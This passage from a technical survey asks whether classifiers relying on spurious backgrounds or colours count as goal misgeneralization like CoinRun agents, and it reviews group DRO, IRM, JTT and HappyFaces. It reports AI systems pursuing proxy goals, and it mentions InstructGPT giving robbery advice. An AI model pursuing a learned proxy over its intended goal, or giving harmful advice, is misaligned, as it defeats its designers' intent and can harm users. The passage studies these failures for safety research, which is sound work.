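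| Training pictures | Usual test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception to the background rule told the birds apart when the pictures had no background. It did so with its original last layer, so the bird features were already connected to the right answers, but the background outweighed them. Waterbirds so far seems to fit the definition well. The network fails on waterbirds on land, retraining one layer of weights on a few hundred pictures fixes most of the failure, and the background looks like the other goal.

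In the bottom row of the table, a network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on the usual pictures, hardly better than the network trained on the skewed data. The grey-background network can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds, so unfamiliar scenery seems to lower accuracy on its own, which is a failure of skill rather than a wrong goal.

### Whether a readable feature is a capability

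One might object that a network can't necessarily classify birds just because the bird can be read off its features. The new last layer is trained on balanced pictures with correct labels, and it learns from them that the bird is what matters, which the original training never made clear. On this view, the experimenter adds the ability to classify birds by retraining the last layer on the network's features.

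*Probing the Probes* (2025) supports this view. It examines *concept activation vectors*, which are directions in a network's features that researchers find by training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from other examples, much as DFR does. It shows that such classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on something that merely accompanies the concept. Balancing the groups protects DFR only against the proxy that the builders listed. For example, DFR lost 30 points when CelebA's blond men wore glasses.

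Le and colleagues looked at what the new last layer uses on photographs of skin lesions, where the proxy is a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Patches appear in nearly half of the benign training pictures and in none of the malignant ones. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. It raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the remaining features responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch, while others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Le and colleagues caution that these findings may not hold for other datasets, and that the maps they used to see what a feature responds to may be inaccurate.

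None of this defeats the capability condition as Shah and colleagues wrote it. They ask whether a little tuning produces good performance, and on Waterbirds it produces over 91% accuracy in every group on new pictures. The same points do weaken the stronger claim that people tend to draw from the result, that the network could classify the birds all along and was aiming at something else. The networks had also trained on a large photograph collection beforehand, and much of their skill with birds probably comes from that training.

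The capability condition rules out some failures, which is a point in its favour. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks without prior training on *Dominoes*, pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, the intended feature, in the bottom half. In one version the two halves always agreed in training, and the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% in the worst group. When the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, retraining only the last layer on the same features still gave high accuracy. When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, retraining did not give high accuracy. Although the networks behaved the same way before retraining, the capability condition therefore classes the first case as pursuit of a wrong goal and the second as lack of a skill.

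A failed test isn't final, though. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features selected from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. How capable a network is therefore depends on how deep into it the tuning goes.

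Shah and colleagues don't run any such test on their own image examples. Besides the wolves, skin lesions and X-rays, they list a widely criticised attempt to predict criminality from faces, where the classifier may have picked up on smiles. For all four, they give the capability as "image feature detection", which is much coarser than the capabilities they list for their agents, such as dodging monsters or imitating another agent. Any image network that has learned anything can detect image features, even one that can't tell a wolf from a husky. The face example fits even less well, because if a face doesn't show whether its owner is a criminal, no amount of tuning will produce a network that can tell, and the case fails the paper's own capability condition for goal misgeneralization.

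### Whether the behaviour fits the other goal

People who apply this definition to image classifiers usually check the capability but assume the other goal without testing it. For Waterbirds that goal is "name the background", which is easy to score. In Le and colleagues' network before retraining, the answers matched the background for 99.6% of landbirds on land, 13.5% of landbirds on water, 27.1% of waterbirds on land and 96.5% of waterbirds on water. With the four groups weighted equally, the answers matched the background 59% of the time and the bird 89% of the time. So the network is much better at the intended task than at the goal it is assumed to pursue.

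Kirichenko and colleagues found a pattern that explains this. The network's score for each label is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Such a network has no single feature as its target, and the background determines the label when the bird is hard to make out or the scenery is very typical.

Other networks fit the background goal better, such as the one Sagawa and colleagues trained for a single pass (6.7% worst-group accuracy) and CLIP fine-tuned without the exceptions (18.7%). Both would probably pass the capability condition, though nobody seems to have retrained their last layers to check. Networks trained on CelebA don't fit at all, because they clearly detect hair colour.

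Shah and colleagues say that the model must do the other task "well". In choosing their own examples, they asked for a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. The usual Waterbirds network doesn't achieve that, but one of their own agents doesn't quite achieve it either. They trained it in 25-step episodes to collect apples in a grid where monsters chase it and shields protect it. In longer episodes, the monsters were soon gone, but it went on collecting shields. It also collected some apples, and they place its goal in the middle of a range between the intended one and "always prefer shields". If a mixture of goals is acceptable there, it is hard to rule out for the Waterbirds network.

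Colored MNIST meets the goal condition best, since an average-loss network follows the colour almost every time in the worst group, and retraining the last layer recovers much of the intended skill. But Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for models that received correct feedback in training, and here the training labels favour colour over shape. They had similar trouble classifying the behaviour of InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The model might have misgeneralized by learning a goal of giving informative answers. But the people who rated its answers may have rewarded such advice, since their instructions put helpfulness above harmlessness, and then the failure would not count.

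### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues go about it differently. They ask which of two kinds of model better explains a policy's behaviour. An *agent* model treats the behaviour as an attempt to earn some reward R. A *device* model treats it as the output of a mechanism, a fixed table d that maps each observation to an action. Before looking at the behaviour, the evaluator assigns every reward a prior probability η_agt(R) and every device a prior probability η_dev(d). For a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces, the two explanations give

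p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η_agt(R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η_dev(d).

By their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the changed environment. The evaluator can then infer which reward R the policy most probably pursues, because the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

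They checked the formula in a 20 by 20 grid, using paths generated by rule. They treated every square the policy could reach as an equally likely goal. A device could observe only whether the square ahead of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The values below are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
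|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders at random until it meets its old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Policy reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that goes to the old place is about eight million times more probable under the agent model than under the device model, since the two logarithms differ by 15.9. The wandering policy is more probable under the device model. So the formula separates the wrong goal from the missing skill, at least for paths that Langosco and colleagues had designed to be clear cases of each. They admit that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

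The other half of the definition, low reward, has no formula. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low" reward and that Shah and colleagues give no formal reference value, although two of their examples include a random policy for comparison. Marklund and colleagues prefer to compare a system with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, because a result can be useful without being the best possible. The choice of reference matters a lot for a classifier. On Waterbirds, the scores of Liu and colleagues' average-loss network range from 72.6% in the worst group to 97.3% when the groups are weighted by their training proportions. All of these scores are better than a coin flip and worse than perfect, so anyone who calls one low has to state the reference and the mixture of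 groups.

### The same formula on a classifier

To apply Definition 2.1 to Waterbirds, we can treat each picture as a one-step episode in which the classifier sees the picture, answers, and gets its reward. For simplicity, we describe a picture only by its type of bird and its background, which gives four kinds of picture. A device is then a table with one of two answers for each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible devices. A goal is a rule that rewards one answer for each kind, so there are also 16 possible goals.

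They are the same sixteen. An agent that gets paid for naming the background names the background, and so does the device whose table lists the background. Suppose both models also allow for the same rate of random slips, as the gridworld calculation does. Then p(τ | R) = p(τ | d) for every matching pair, and the likelihoods cancel. For a classifier that always answers by the background, tested on many pictures,

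p_agt(τ) / p_dev(τ) ≈ η_agt(name the background) / η_dev(answer by the background).

Only the priors are left, and more test pictures will not help. The table gives the probability that the classifier is an agent, assuming agent and device start out equally likely.

| Goals considered | Devices considered | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Name the bird" and "name the background" | All 16 tables | 0.89 |
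| All 16 | All 16 tables | 0.50 |
| All 16 | "Answer by the bird" and "answer by the background" | 0.11 |
| "Name the bird" and "name the background" | Any table with a separate entry for every single picture | Practically 1 |

The top row is 8/9 because the priors are 1/2 and 1/16. The bottom row is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. Any classifier that follows a simple rule on the list of goals, even a colour sensor, would get much the same result, since hardly any of the possible tables follow such a rule.

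In the gridworld the priors mattered less. Naming one square as the goal settles which way to move from every other square, so a goal describes the behaviour much more briefly than a table of moves would. A one-step classifier has no such steps to predict. Langosco and colleagues give a related reason for studying agents. They say that an agent's capability roughly means understanding how the environment works, and its goal roughly corresponds to understanding the reward. A classifier's answer doesn't change the next picture, so it has no environment to understand in this sense.

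The calculation above applies to a classifier that uses only the background. The usual Waterbirds network makes mistakes, but "name the bird" is the rule that best matches its answers, so most priors would make the intended goal the most probable one.

### Reasons to call it a different phenomenon

The main difference is that a classifier gives only one label, so it never shows skill in getting to the wrong place as the CoinRun agent did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) counts a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. A bird classifier can do its job without predicting what its answer will lead to.

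*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning in classifiers, but with an emphasis on shortcut *reward functions* instead of shortcut *policies*. A shortcut policy is a direct rule from input to output, such as "snow, therefore wolf". A shortcut reward function is a target, such as "get to the corner of the maze", and each unfamiliar maze requires a new route to reach it. A system that has learned such a target uses all its route-finding skill to get to the wrong place. In the one-step case the distinction disappears, because every reward function has exactly one rule for earning it.

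The two failures also differ in the harm they can cause. The worst a misled classifier can do is give the wrong label. That may be terrible for a patient whose melanoma it misses, but any further effect depends on what people or other systems do with the label. An agent that keeps acting towards a wrong goal can cause further harm through its own actions.

Ngo and colleagues add that competence can make a wrong goal worse. Their example is an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates the reward. Better predictions normally make the agent fail less, but if the reward estimates are systematically biased, better predictions make it pursue the wrong thing more effectively. On Waterbirds, general improvement has mostly helped. The larger DINOv2 networks did better in their worst groups, and Izmailov and colleagues found that networks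 with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also had better worst-group accuracy after retraining. This is what one would expect if the failures came from a lack of skill. A classifier can get worse if it learns to recognise water better and not birds, but then it has improved only at using the proxy.

### Reasons to call it the same phenomenon

These differences all concern what happens after the system has learned the proxy, but the way it learns the proxy looks much the same in both cases. Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to underspecified training data and inductive biases. They expect the system to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended feature or that occur more often than the reward. Apart from the point about frequency, this is the usual explanation of why networks learn to rely on backgrounds.

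One experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is nearly an image benchmark. An agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without passing through the line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent had to find its way there, but its goal was wrong because it preferred colour over shape, and Colored MNIST presents a network with a similar choice.

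Some agents also keep a proxy despite evidence against it, which weakens the contrast between CoinRun, where a few exceptions made the failure much rarer, and Waterbirds, where much of it remains. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

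Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a formal setting to compare training objectives for agents, and it also covers Waterbirds. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the later ones are distinguishing. If each Waterbirds picture is a level, the distinguishing levels are the conflict groups, with α = 5% and β = 50%. CelebA fits badly because non-blond women make up much of the training set, which brings α to 45%. They also assume that the reward in the distinguishing levels reliably favours the true goal, which they say mirrors the work on spurious correlations, but Colored MNIST violates this assumption.

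Research on language models has begun to borrow ideas from work on worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn to call a tool in response to a cue that only correlated with needing it in training, and it discusses the problem in terms of average-loss training and failing minority groups. Calling the wrong tool is an action, and the agent's next observation depends on it.

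The agent's goal is also less clear than the comparison suggests. The test with the permeable wall in CoinRun showed that training had left two proxies in one system, "move right" in the actor and the wall in the critic. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's proxy as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Both definitions depend only on behaviour, so they would attribute the actor's goal to the agent. But the actor learns from the critic's estimates, so the goal they attribute might have changed if training had continued in the altered levels.

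Some readers have called the agent examples capability failures too, because the agent has no means of adapting when the environment changes. Langosco and colleagues come close to this view when they introduce their example by saying that the agent might not *recognise* the coin in a new position. If so, the CoinRun agent resembles a network that can't identify a bird on an unfamiliar background. Researchers could test this by briefly fine-tuning the trained agent on levels with moved coins and measuring how quickly it learns to collect them. Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues instead infer the capability from the skill the agent displays, which shows that it can jump but gives little evidence about whether it can find a coin. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that capability failures and wrong-goal failures overlap in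 agents that propose their own targets and plan towards them. Judging a target includes judging whether and how the agent could reach it, which is itself a capability.

On the evidence so far, a classifier's reliance on a proxy probably has the same origin as an agent's goal misgeneralization, but the two systems can do different things with the proxy once they have learned it. The benchmarks are therefore reasonable evidence about which features training tends to select, but poor evidence about how a system would behave if it pursued the wrong feature as a goal.

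The table below applies both definitions, with last-layer retraining as the quick tuning. The goal must be a single plain rule. The agent-or-device definition uses the priors from the top row above, which compares two simple goals with all the tables.

| Dataset | Can do the intended task after tuning | Behaviour fits another goal | Quick-tuning definition | Agent-or-device definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
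| Wolves in snow | Untested | Yes, "find snow" | Undecided | Wrong goal |
| Colored MNIST | Mostly (3% → 60%, ceiling 75%) | Yes, "name the colour" | Not a wrong goal, because the training labels favour colour | Wrong goal |
| Dominoes without exceptions, digit or clothing below | Yes | Yes, "read the top half" | Wrong goal | Wrong goal |
| Dominoes without exceptions, car or truck below | Not well | Yes, "read the top half" | Missing capability | Wrong goal |
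| Waterbirds, usual version | Yes (69% → 91%) | Poorly, 59% of answers | Borderline, probably not | Intended goal, with errors |
| Waterbirds without exceptions | Probably (94% on grey) | Partly, better in some networks than others | Borderline, probably yes for the worst networks | Depends on the network |
| CelebA | Yes (44% → 89%) | No | Not a wrong goal | Intended goal, with errors |
| CivilComments | Mostly (61% → 79%) | No | Not a wrong goal | Intended goal, with errors |
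| MultiNLI | Little change (67% → 73%) | No sign of it | Not a wrong goal | Intended goal, with errors |
| FMoW | Little (31% → 42%) | No, the regions don't conflict with the label | Not a wrong goal | Intended goal, with errors |
| CoinRun, for comparison | Inferred from its skill with obstacles | Yes, "move right" | Wrong goal, if it can find coins | Wrong goal, by description and not by calculation |

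## Train the proxy away, with and without knowing it

Another way to find out why a network relies on a proxy is to change its training and see whether the reliance goes away. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it compares into three tiers by the group labels they need. Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining need group labels only on the validation set, and a few methods need none. Methods that need fewer labels would be more useful against a wrong goal, because a designer who can mark every conflict example already knows what the proxy is.

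### A group label on every training example

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the mean loss of ordinary training with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The trainer has to know every example's group, but the network never receives it as an input. To optimise this with small random batches, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group and alternate between updating the weights and updating the network:

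1. Pick a group at random, then pick an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · loss on the example), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

Suppose that four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, that η_q is 0.01, and that the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other three groups. After a hundred draws from each group, waterbirds on land have 69% of the weight, compared with 1.2%, their share of the data, in average-loss training. In a real run, the loss on them would fall as the network improved, their weight would stop growing, and another group could overtake them. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

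The method doesn't work well without a limit on how closely the network can fit its training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
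| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it makes little difference whether training minimizes the average loss or the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Networks could then no longer fit every example, and the objective determined which ones they failed to fit. The network trained on average loss failed to fit the exceptions. The group DRO network fitted 97.5% of the waterbirds on land in training, and its average accuracy on new pictures was still 96.6%.

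Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly when nothing limits the fit. They did on CelebA, and on MultiNLI they scored 65.7% and 66.4%. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was ahead by 17 points, a gap too large to be explained by the size of the test set. The extra weight on the exceptions early in training may have an effect that lasts after the loss has vanished, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

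Group DRO succeeded with the same pictures and network design as average-loss training, so the 56 waterbirds on land contained enough information to learn from. Average-loss training ignored it because getting every one of those birds wrong lowers training accuracy by only 1.2 points. But this small penalty can't be the whole explanation, since increasing the penalty changed nothing in the converged CelebA networks. A network that can memorise the exceptions can fit the training data without learning what they have in common. Izmailov and colleagues' last-layer experiments support this, since average-loss training had already produced usable bird features.

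Even with the strong penalty, the group DRO network was 15.4 points less accurate on new waterbirds on land than on those in its training set, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is chosen on the validation data. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight than it would based on measured loss alone. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

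The other, simpler variation gives every group an equal share of the training throughout. After a search over settings, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, where group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. On these two datasets, then, most of the benefit comes from giving the exceptions more weight, and only a little from finding the worst group during training. On MultiNLI, however, equal shares scored 64.8%, worse than the 66.4% of average-loss training, while group DRO got 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think that equal shares overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. They also prove that for networks, whose loss is not a simple bowl shape, there may be no fixed set of group weights that leads to the solution group DRO would find.

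Later work has mostly found limits. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) varied how often the colour matches the label in Colored MNIST. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% with an 80% match to 70.7% with a 95% match and 38.7% with a 99% match. Average-loss training scored 8.5% with a 99% match, so the group labels still helped, but they couldn't make up for the shortage of conflict examples. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also finds that methods of this family have difficulty with very small groups, which don't cover the variety of cases they stand for. This is probably why group DRO lost 30 points on Jo and colleagues' blond men once they wore glasses.

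More proxies make it worse, because each two-valued proxy doubles the number of groups. With two labels, five such proxies make 64 groups, and some of those will be nearly empty. If the conflict groups are completely empty, as in the wolf task, the maximum runs only over wolves with snow and huskies without it, so group DRO only balances the two labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds the practical objection that all the training and validation data need group labels, which often don't exist.

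### Several environments and no groups

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires less of the trainer, who doesn't have to name the proxy or say which examples conflict with it, but does have to split the training data into environments in which the proxy's strength differs. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the aim as finding a representation of the data on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average label for any given value of the representation must be the same in all environments, which can be checked.

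Minimising the loss in the worst environment would still leave a model relying on colour in Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues show that doing so is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, so every weighted average favours colour. Group DRO avoids this problem because colour always predicts the wrong label in two of its groups.

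The condition in its pure form is hard to optimise, because it places one search for a best classifier inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, turns it into a penalty. It multiplies the network's output Φ by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing w would reduce the loss R_e in environment e:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Colored MNIST can illustrate the effect of the penalty. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The average label of a red image is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. A network that uses only colour does best overall by predicting 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. This is too confident for the first environment, where the derivative is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.07, and not confident enough for the second, where it is −0.07. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squares,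 or 0.0098λ. A network that uses only the digit predicts 0.5 or −0.5, which is right for both environments, so its penalty is zero. But its loss summed over the two environments is higher, at 0.75 against 0.51. The digit network therefore has a lower total of loss and penalty than the colour network only if λ is above roughly 25.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST and averaged over ten runs:

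| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Average loss, images in grey | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Always following the colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, a drop of 75 points, while a digit rule doesn't drop at all. A network that goes by the colour in a share b of its answers should therefore lose about 75b points. On that estimate the average-loss network follows the colour 94% of the time and the IRM network 5% of the time. (The estimate is rough, since memorised training images also widen the gap. The average-loss network must have memorised some, because no rule based on colour and digit gets above 85% in training.)

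So the network could drop the proxy without anybody telling it that the proxy was colour, which would help a designer worried about unknown proxies. But the result depends on how the settings were chosen. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all the environments, including the test one. Average-loss training did not get this advantage, and no designer would have it before deployment. When Kamath and colleagues reran both methods with a hundred random choices of settings, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But choosing the network with the lowest IRM objective on the training environments would have given one that did worse in the test than always answering 0.

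Their main objection goes deeper than tuning. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, so that they can solve for the optimum exactly. The digit now agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment the colour agrees only 10% of the time. These are the losses of the exact solutions, where always answering 0 would lose 0.50:

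| Environment | Average loss | IRM as defined | IRM with the practical penalty at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour right 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour right 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRM as defined produces a predictor that doesn't use colour and has the same loss in every environment. The practical version produces one that relies on colour even more than a predictor trained on average loss does, and a larger λ increases this reliance.

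The penalty fails because it tests only whether the answers are right on balance, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the first training environment, the digit and the colour agree in 74% of cases, where the practical solution answers 0.956 and the average label is 0.946. In the other 26%, it answers 0.294 and the average label is 0.385. Weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the answer, the two errors sum to zero, so the derivative is zero too. The errors from the same two answers also cancel in the second environment. Kamath and colleagues get the same predictor from any number of training environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time.

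All three solutions follow the digit whenever the two features disagree, and differ only in how confident they are. They therefore have the same accuracy, 90% in every group, and would have appeared equally free of the proxy on a worst-group accuracy benchmark. Accuracy depends only on which side of zero an answer falls, so it can miss a dependence on the proxy that is too small to change the answer. When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRM and average-loss training had about the same test loss. IRM's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed the grey image and the colour separately.

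Small samples can also make IRM fail. When the colour is wrong exactly 10, 20 and 30% of the time in the three environments, and the digit exactly 25% of the time in each, both versions of IRM find the rule that ignores colour. When Kamath and colleagues shifted these rates by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling would, the strict form of the practical version output 0 for every input. This may be why IRM recovered little of the loss due to colour when *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) trained it on 500 images. But IRM did much better than average-loss training on the text datasets with reversed shortcuts in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

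For the question about goals, IRM's most serious limit is that, by design, it can discard a proxy only if the proxy's strength varies across the training environments. In the ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "go to the coin" are equally stable however one divides the levels. Kamath and colleagues construct a case of this kind with two features, either of which would support a perfectly invariant rule. One rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss between 0.455 and 0.50, depending on the environment. If the second rule has the lower loss in every training environment, IRM picks it, although its worst-case loss is higher. When more than one invariant rule is available, the training loss decides among them, as it would have without IRM.

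### Conflict examples that nobody has marked

Often the training data do contain exceptions to the proxy, but nobody has annotated them. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, uses the network's own reliance on the proxy to find them:

1. Train a first network with average-loss training, limited so that it can't fit everything.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. This is the *error set*.
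3. Copy every example in the error set several times, so that it counts for more.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data, again with average-loss training.

The limit in step 1 is essential, because a network trained until it fits the whole training set has no errors to collect. The network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped early is closer to what step 2 needs, because it depended so heavily on the background that it classified only 7.1% of the training waterbirds on land correctly. It would therefore put 52 of the 56 in the error set.

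Liu and colleagues checked how well the detector works. On Waterbirds, the error set caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and on CelebA 94.7% of the blond men. It also caught a lot else. They report how many times more often each group occurs in the error set than in the training set, and multiplying by the group sizes gives the make-up of the two error sets:

| Group | Share of the training set | Approximate share of the error set |
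|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% |
| Blond man | 0.9% | 9% |
| Blond woman | 14% | 76% |
| Man, not blond | 41% | 13% |
| Woman, not blond | 44% | under 1% |

More than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background points to the right label, and about 85% of the CelebA error set is blond people. So in both datasets, copying the error set does much to balance the labels, in addition to any effect on the proxy. This fits the drop in average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%, which would be expected if the new network predicted "blond" more readily for everyone. JTT's success on CelebA is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that reliance on gender caused the failure. Colored MNIST is a cleaner case because its two labels are about equally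 common. In Jo and colleagues' reruns, worst-group accuracy there was 3.4% with average-loss training and 67.3% with JTT.

Here are Liu and colleagues' own worst-group accuracies, along with how much of the distance from average-loss training to group DRO the method covers:

| Dataset | Average loss | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 71% |
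| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 45% |
| CivilComments | 59.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 94% |

The shares average 73%, the figure on the paper's conference slides. The abstract in the conference proceedings says 85%, which doesn't match these scores. JTT did worst on MultiNLI, where the error set included only two thirds of the worst group and only 2.2% of the examples in the set belonged to that group.

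Methods that pick out difficult examples while training a single network did less well. CVaR DRO, for example, minimises the loss on the share of examples with the highest loss at each point in training, regardless of group. It scored 69.5% on Waterbirds, slightly lower than training on the average loss. Liu and colleagues stress that JTT instead chooses which examples to copy only once, from the errors of the first network, and doesn't keep adjusting to the examples that are difficult for the final network.

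JTT, as Liu and colleagues used it, relied on some knowledge of the proxy. Someone has to choose how long to train the first network and how many copies to make, and they chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. *SAGE* (2026) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them, which is lower than Liu and colleagues got from average-loss training. Its average accuracy is 88.0% either way, so a developer who looked only at the average couldn't tell the two networks apart. Nearly all of the benefit on CelebA evidently came from a small set of pictures already labeled with the proxy.

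More recent methods have closed most of the remaining gap to group DRO. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, SSA and GIC, which infer the groups and then train on them, scored 89.8% and 89.4% on CelebA, against 89.3% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, SSA scored 89.0%, against 90.6% for group DRO. These methods, too, usually rely on some prior knowledge. SSA infers the groups using a small validation set, and GIC compares the training data with a carefully chosen reference set. The 2026 comparison in *SAGE* includes DISC, which uses no group labels and scores 88.7% on Waterbirds. But DISC starts from what Jo and colleagues describe as a bank of candidate proxies, so someone must think of the right kind of feature in advance.

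JTT's results fit Joshi and colleagues' observation that networks pick up simple proxies early, and they show that a network can also learn the intended feature when exceptions to the proxy are weighted more heavily. For an agent, the equivalent would be to collect the training episodes that an early policy handles badly and replay them. This could help only if the proxy and the reward diverged in some episodes, which never happened in the original CoinRun training.

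### No labelled conflict examples at all

When the proxy and the intended feature agree on every labelled example, reweighting the examples cannot distinguish them. The company Aligned AI built a benchmark for this situation in 2022 and announced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. It is one of the few image benchmarks whose makers explicitly present them as tests of goal misgeneralization.

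The HappyFaces dataset consists of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled part, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face SAD. An ordinary network trained on it will probably learn to read the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That is the wrong goal if the designers wanted an emotion classifier but the right one if they wanted a program that extracts text, and the labelled pictures don't show which they wanted. This is the same objection raised about CoinRun. Aligned AI responds that a system in this position should come up with both readings and ask.

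The benchmark also has an unlabelled part with all four combinations of word and expression. Aligned AI calls pictures where the two conflict *cross type*, and their share of the unlabelled part is the *mix rate*. An entry has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. They are tested on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination, and Aligned AI keeps another test set private.

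The published method closest to this task was DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). It has two stages, as the name suggests. In the first, it trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but give answers on the unlabelled data that differ from each other as much as possible. For two classifiers f₁ and f₂, the objective has roughly the form

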